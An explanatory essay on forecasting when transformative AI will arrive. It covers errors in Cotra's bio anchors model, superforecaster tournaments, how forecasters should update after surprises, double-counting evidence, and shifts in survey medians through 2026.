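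Many participants estimated the current cost of a training run and applied a modest multiplier, and some had noticed that costs seemed stuck at around $10 million. Starting from present values and adjusting cautiously may also have produced the low benchmark forecasts. Hadshar reports that by 2023 Epoch AI was estimating the cost of a large training run at $60 million, already above the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024. Computing had also become cheaper than their 90% range allowed. These misses are better evidence than the MATH results that the superforecasters' errors carry over to timelines, because estimates of the arrival date depend directly on spending and prices.

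The effect doesn't depend on Cotra's biological estimates. Hadshar repeated the exercise with a 2023 model from Epoch AI that uses trends in language models to estimate the computing required for transformative AI. The median arrival date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the XPT experts' inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Spending growth was again the largest cause of the differences.

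Correcting the inputs might barely change the superforecasters' own timelines, however. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance that enough computing will be affordable by 2070. When the organisers asked them directly, their median probability of transformative AI by then was 3.75%. If transformative AI cannot arrive before the computing does, these figures imply about a one in nine chance that it arrives by 2070 given that the computing does. If better inputs doubled the 35% to 70% and the one in nine stayed the same, their overall probability would rise only to 7.5%. Most of their doubt was about whether computing is enough, and forecasts of spending or prices don't test that.

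According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's inputs for spending and the price of computing were fairly close, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. She relied mainly on a study of an easy image-recognition task, where most of the simple improvements had already happened. She also warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

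Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computing grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Astral Codex Ten puts the growth needed at about a trillion-fold. That takes 21.6 years at 3.6-fold a year and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold, so counting from 2020 gives a date of about 2042 or 2032. The researcher John Crox got a similar answer when he reran Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model with Epoch AI's figures, which moved the date from 2043 to 2030.

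The 2030 date is unconfirmed. Astral Codex Ten notes that it matches what people now expect, but those expectations could be wrong. The amount of computing required is also still a guess. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls that estimate the hard part of the problem and says Cotra got it seriously wrong. Astral Codex Ten argues that the errors in the estimate mostly cancel, since dropping every anchor except the most plausible one, a human brain planning over hours or days, hardly changes the result.

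At 10.7-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by about one year. But the evolution anchor puts the requirement at 10⁴⁵ operations, and GPT-3 took about 10²³. If that anchor were right, closing the gap of 22 factors of ten would take about 21 years even at the faster rate.

### A target with no trend line

Unlike benchmark forecasts, forecasts of transformative AI have no current score to start from and no exact definition of what counts as the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares two median dates from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two events sound nearly the same. Wording the same question differently can shift the answer by another 10 to 15 years.

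The XPT shows the same problem within one group. The superforecasters' median forecasts were a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by then. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation, and transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds the previous record by more than 15%. Hadshar also found that their median for such growth by 2100 was 3%, lower than for 2070. If each person's answers had been consistent, the median could not have fallen, so some people must have contradicted themselves. Someone who is unsure what the question means cannot draw a precise lesson about it from MATH.

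A benchmark record needs only one team to publish a good result, but transformative AI requires systems with the right abilities, companies and governments that put them to work, and an economy that changes as a result. Suppose each of these steps has a 70% chance by some date, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all three is then 34%. If a run of beaten benchmark forecasts raises the chance of the first step to 90%, the chance of all three rises only to 44%.

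In METR's survey, people disagreed most about the later steps. The experts gave a median chance of more than 18% to each of four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Asking both groups to assume that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold did not close the gap.

Counting steps can also mislead in the other direction, because there may be more than one route. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's model by arguing that if current methods turned out to be slow, researchers would look for new ones, so the date should be earlier than any single route suggests. If two independent routes each have a 34% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 57%.

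### Are timelines too narrow?

The evidence that short-term forecasts are overconfident is mixed, since the AI Digest respondents' ranges were about the right width for benchmarks but too narrow for revenue.

Errors in a growth rate compound over decades. A forecaster who expects effective computing to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grows 10.7-fold, is wrong by a factor of three after one year and by a factor of more than 50,000 after ten. In the earlier calculation, where effective computing must grow by twelve factors of ten, the wait is 12 years at the faster rate, 22 at the rate Cotra expected, and 43 at half Cotra's rate on a logarithmic scale. A reasonable timeline forecast has to cover much of that range.

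Cotra's forecast understated the uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. Her model gave less than a 10% chance that it would arrive as early as many forecasters now think most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research identified a cause in 2022, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. The model used single numbers for the rates at which computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, when it should have used ranges that could change over time.

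Past forecasts are little help in deciding how wide a range of dates a timeline should cover. The blogger niplav analysed forecasts on Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where people record personal predictions, and found that those made long before the outcome were generally less accurate. But forecasts on longer-running questions were slightly more accurate overall, perhaps because people ask easier questions about the distant future. The data did not show how far ahead forecasting becomes no better than chance.

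The XPT's organisers could not pay people for accuracy about 2100 either. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, they tried rewarding participants for predicting one another's answers, hoping to identify reliable long-range forecasters early. That could work if careful people also understand other views well, but it could equally reward people for knowing the consensus.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

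## How should a surprised forecaster change a timeline?

Eli Lifland badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. In the summer of 2022, his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* moved his median date for transformative AI from about 2060 to about 2050. A reader suggested that because forecasts kept missing in the same direction, people should expect human-level AI sooner than they had thought. The reader also suggested that because detailed reasoning about AI kept failing, people should rely more on the outside view, in this case the general record of how long hard technical problems take.

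The two suggestions lead to different dates. The reader had compiled a rough list of how long people took to solve famous technical challenges, and it suggested a median of about 35 years for human-level AI. That points to 2057, later than the date Lifland had just adopted, although the reader would have shortened the estimate because machine learning was moving quickly.

Lifland replied that a few data points should not weigh too heavily, and cited the inconclusive 2021 analysis of Metaculus questions. He considered MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average question in that analysis, but not enough to strongly outweigh it. Yet his own median had moved by ten years, for reasons that included MATH, Daniel Kokotajlo's work and second thoughts about his own earlier scepticism. He called his method "very brittle" because he was adjusting by feel for how surprising the results were, without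 a clear idea of which abilities AI still lacked.

### Four responses

A surprised forecaster can move the date earlier, rely on the outside view, widen the range of dates, or change very little. The table applies each response to the forecast Lifland held before the surprise. The first and last rows are his, and the others are illustrations. The outside-view row assumes that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it has not arrived already.

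| Response | Chance by 2036 | Median | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland before the surprise | Just over 10% | 2060 | About 67% |
| Move every date ten years earlier | 27% | 2050 | 71% |
| Widen the range, keep the median | 20% | 2060 | 60% |
| Adopt a 35-year outside view | 24% | 2057 | 79% |
| Change little | 11% | 2059 | 67% |
| Lifland afterwards | About 20% | About 2050 | Not stated |

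The medians differ by up to ten years, but three of the four responses roughly double the chance of transformative AI by 2036. Someone planning for the next 14 years would have similar reasons to act under any of those three. Lifland's revision combined two of them. He moved his median ten years earlier, but his probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose less than it would have under a plain shift. He also kept a substantial chance of very late dates, which he called a fat right tail.

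Moving the date earlier makes most sense if whatever made the benchmark forecasts too low also affected the timeline. How far to move it depends on whether AI is further along than expected, improving faster, or both. Suppose a forecaster thinks some ability has to double ten more times and each doubling takes six months, so the wait is five years. The forecaster then learns that AI is already two doublings further along. At the old speed the wait falls to four years, but if a doubling now takes four months, it falls to two years and eight months.

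Forecasters have revised their expectations of AI progress in both directions. In 2024, AI companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, more than two-thirds of their improvement came from giving them more time to think. Companies could not repeat that gain until they had many more chips, so analysts came to expect slower progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes its author's change from expecting slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting noticeably faster progress. One reason was that AI systems had turned out to be more useful for AI research than expected, which speeds up that research.

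The best argument for widening the range comes from Lifland's scoring record. On Metaculus questions about quantities, outcomes he had considered very unlikely happened too often, and he concluded that his tails were too short, though his most confident yes-or-no forecasts were almost all right. A timeline is a forecast of a quantity, so it probably has the same fault. Scott Alexander gives a wide timeline in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, with a 25% chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He keeps some probability on later dates partly because some smart people expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology.

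However, widening a timeline in both directions is a poor response to misses that all fall on one side. Beaten benchmark forecasts are no reason to make very late dates more likely, unless they also show that the forecaster understands AI less well than he thought.

Lifland's mistakes about COVID-19 best illustrate the case for the outside view. He reasoned from a simple model of herd immunity and was very sceptical that deaths would continue at their earlier pace after vaccination. On a question about when the United States would pass one million deaths, he pushed his forecast as late as the site allowed and lost 212 points. He thinks he would have done better to study past pandemics. But taking the outside view still requires choosing which past cases to count. New language benchmarks have often been beaten within a year or two, while the reader's list of technical challenges suggested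 decades, and transformative AI doesn't clearly belong with either.

A forecaster is right to change their timeline only a little if they already expected the result, doubt that the test has much to do with when advanced AI will arrive, or have good evidence that the beaten forecasters were careless. A small change may also make sense if a larger one wouldn't affect any decision. After revising her timeline in 2022, Ajeya Cotra was unsure how much moving around within her range mattered for what she should do. But a stubborn forecaster would also change little, so someone who says they expected a result should be able to point to a forecast that gave it a reasonable probability.

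### The rule against predictable surprise

A forecaster who thinks the next result will probably beat their stated median should raise it now, because it is not really their median. Rational forecasters correct a bias as soon as they recognise it, so they cannot expect results to keep landing on one known side of their median.

People often extend this rule to changes of mind. They argue that if you expect to hold an earlier date for transformative AI next year, you should move your date today. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky complaining about people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Lewis thinks the extended rule is too strong. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, so a small move one way can be likely if a large,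 unlikely move the other way balances it.

Timelines often have a high chance of moving slightly later and a small chance of moving much earlier. Suppose transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, so the average wait is 20 years. If a year passes without it, the average wait is still 20 years, so the expected date moves one year later. If it arrives in the first year, the expected date moves 19 years earlier. The first outcome has a 95% chance and the second 5%, so the expected change is zero (0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19). A forecaster with this timeline can be 95% sure of naming a later date next year and still be rational.

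Passing time pushes forecast dates later, so it can't explain a series of moves towards earlier dates, but other kinds of lopsided uncertainty can. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that transformative AI arrives in 2035 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2070. The expected date is 2049. If evidence soon shows which date is right, the forecast will probably move 14 years earlier, though it may move 21 years later.

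A large enough change in a forecast suggests that the earlier forecast was a mistake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that you should never think it more than 50% likely that your probability of something will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Lifland's probability of transformative AI by 2036 roughly doubled after the surprise, so he should have given that at most about a 50% chance beforehand. Cotra's rose from 15% to 35% in two years, and she should have given that at most a 43% chance. Neither change is unlikely enough to suggest a mistake. A rise from 5% to 40% would be stronger evidence of one, since the forecaster should have given it at most a 12.5% chance.

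Carlsmith found that he had broken the rule in a report on the risk of catastrophe from AI. He had put the chance of sufficiently advanced systems by 2070 at 65% and the chance of catastrophe by then at 5%. Together these estimates implied that if he lived to see such systems, he would put the chance of catastrophe at about 8%. He expected to be much more frightened than that, so he concluded that the 5% was too low.

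The same check works on a timeline. Suppose that in 2021 a forecaster's expected date was 2060. They gave a 10% chance that a system would solve half of MATH within a year, and would have moved the date to 2050 if one did. For the average of the two possible new dates, weighted by their probabilities, to stay at 2060, they must move the date to about 2061 if no system does. A forecaster who moves the date ten years earlier after every surprise and leaves it unchanged in every uneventful year is breaking the rule, even if each move looks sensible at the time.

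It helps to decide on such moves in advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, recommends that governments choose observable triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own or AI automating more than half of AI research. It argues that either event would require planners to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines.

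### Correcting once, and correcting twice

Repeated misses in the same direction are evidence of bias, but how much to correct for them depends on how sure the forecaster was of being unbiased. Of the six Hypermind forecasts that Steinhardt graded, five were too low. Suppose a forecaster in that crowd was initially as confident as if they had already seen ten results, five above their median and five below. With the six new results, ten of 16 are above the median, so the next result has a 62.5% chance of being above it. If the forecast is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 10 points, the median should rise by about three points. If the forecaster's initial confidence was equivalent to only two results, one above and one below, the chance is six in eight, or 75%, and the median should rise by about seven points. Both figures are somewhat too high because the six results were not independent.

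These corrections are small compared with the MATH miss, and they apply to benchmark forecasts, not directly to a date for transformative AI. Lewis adds that it takes a substantial record across many questions to tell whether a forecaster updates too slowly. He guesses that less able forecasters usually overreact to recent news instead.

A surprised forecaster sometimes needs to correct only once. After the 2022 misses, Steinhardt made his own forecasts, and when he graded them in *AI forecasting two years in*, they were off by a few points in each direction. Adjusting further upward would have improved his MMLU forecast but made his MATH forecast worse.

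Forecasters who learn from each other can count the same surprise twice without noticing. Lifland had built his timeline from Cotra's model and then adjusted it for MATH. Cotra also adjusted for the beaten benchmark forecasts when she revised her timeline in 2022. If Lifland had then moved towards her new date because she had changed her mind, he would have counted part of the MATH result again. His first adjustment multiplied the odds of transformative AI by 2036 by about 2.25. Applying the same factor again would have taken him from 20% to 36%.

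A forecaster can also count the same progress twice when updating a model. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest error in Cotra's 2020 model was in how fast algorithms improve. Rerunning the model with the true rate already accounts for much of the progress that beat the benchmark forecasts. Shortening the timeline by another five years because AI forecasts are usually too low would count that progress again.

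Cotra's recent forecasts show how hard it is to know which way to correct. She graded her 2025 predictions in a post on Planned Obsolescence and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. Correcting for the benchmark error would have meant lowering the next forecasts. But in January 2026 she predicted how long a task AI systems would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, and within weeks her forecast looked far too low.

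Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. She had relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year and added a little, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The table shows where different trends would have led from the record at the time, about five hours.

| Trend | Doubling time | Implied record at the end of 2026 |
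|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | About 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | About 43 hours |
| 2025 alone | About 3.5 months | About 54 hours |

In February 2026, METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, and in March it corrected a bug and lowered the figure to about 12. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR's tests contain few tasks that long. Cotra now guesses that the record will pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone can still measure it. Extending the 2025 trend from 12 hours gives about the same figure, so she has accepted both a higher level and a faster rate but has made no extra adjustment for having been wrong.

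Her long-range forecast barely moved. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI companies would fully automate their research by the end of 2026, meaning that firing all the human technical staff would slow progress by only a quarter. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high. After the new results, 10% seemed about right to her again. She thinks full automation also requires research judgement and creativity, which tests of software tasks do not measure.

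### How the dates have moved

In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. Beaten benchmark forecasts were a minor reason. She listed seven reasons, roughly in order of importance, and unexpectedly fast progress came sixth. The most important was a lower bar for transformative AI, since she now thought automating AI research would be enough to start very rapid change. She also narrowed her range. Her probability rose from 10% to 60% over about 32 years in the 2020 forecast and over about 24 years in the new one.

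A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten questioned whether Cotra was responding to evidence. The reader quoted her as saying that the changes to her timeline came mostly from thinking and talking to people, not from events in the world, and asked why they should then move in the same direction as opinion around her. New arguments can justify a new date, but there is no general reason for them to favour an earlier one. Cotra had raised the problem herself, noting that most of the people she knew believed in short timelines and that she spent far more time imagining fast progress than slow. She also saw a pressure in the other direction, since a large change would make her earlier work look unreasonable.

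AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning researchers show the clearest movement towards earlier dates. In the 2016 survey, respondents' median estimate was that machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round. The table adds the later rounds, with the answers to a similar question about automating every occupation.

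| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 are a change of opinion. The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and mid-2022, when the record on the MATH benchmark was broken. Most of the shift came in the following year, after ChatGPT's release.

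The answers about occupations moved by 66 years between 2022 and 2024, compared with 17 for tasks. Some of that movement may come from respondents answering two questions about nearly the same event more consistently. The respondents also change between surveys, and only about 10% of those invited to the 2024 survey responded. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

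The RAND review notes that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and treats this agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal than any one of them. But the methods are less independent than the review suggests. Lifland started from Cotra's model, and forecasters of every kind read about the same new systems. Their agreement is still evidence for earlier dates, but weaker evidence than if each had reached its date separately.

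Forecasters have recently moved their timelines in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) charts AGI dates from well-known forecasters who have published at least two. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community all moved later, and only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Everyone on the chart who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The forecasters use different definitions of AGI, and the chart's author had to guess some of their ranges.

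Before that, according to the RAND review, Metaculus estimates for both a weaker and a stronger version of general AI had gone from about 50 years away to about five. The later move to more distant dates shows that the crowd was not simply subtracting years by habit. It does not show that the crowd had overcorrected, since another year without general AI pushes a date later anyway. Under the rule against predictable surprise, we would expect people who had already allowed for their bias to change their forecasts in both directions, though people who overreact to each year's news could also do so.

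The chart's author draws a riskier lesson. He sees from others' revisions how he may soon revise his own dates, and takes that as a reason to revise them now. This is sound if the others know something he doesn't, but if they are responding to results he has already taken into account, he is counting those results twice.

By August 2026, Lifland's group was making only small changes to its timelines. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them, because the group has better models and more evidence. Better evidence can justify narrowing the range instead of widening it, but the group has previously moved its dates both earlier and later, which is a reason for caution.

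The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same members of its LEAP panel in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. It reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point.

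The same 2026 survey put the median date for AGI at 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100, which both groups considered 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an unconditional median in the late 2050s. The definition is demanding, since AI must outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute gives no earlier AGI date for comparison, so the survey doesn't show whether the forecasts have changed.

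Critics have objected to how LEAP words some of its questions. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the slowest of the three scenarios offered to the panel described very fast progress, which could have pulled answers upward. One of the survey's researchers replied that panelists chose the best match and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. The critique also cites an earlier survey by the institute, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% in one format and one in 15 million in another. An effect that large would far outweigh a rise of 0.2 on a ten-point scale. But wording that stays the same should affect both rounds in much the same way, so LEAP's small shift is better evidence of changed minds than the 17-year shift in AI Impacts' surveys, which asked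 a different group of researchers each time.
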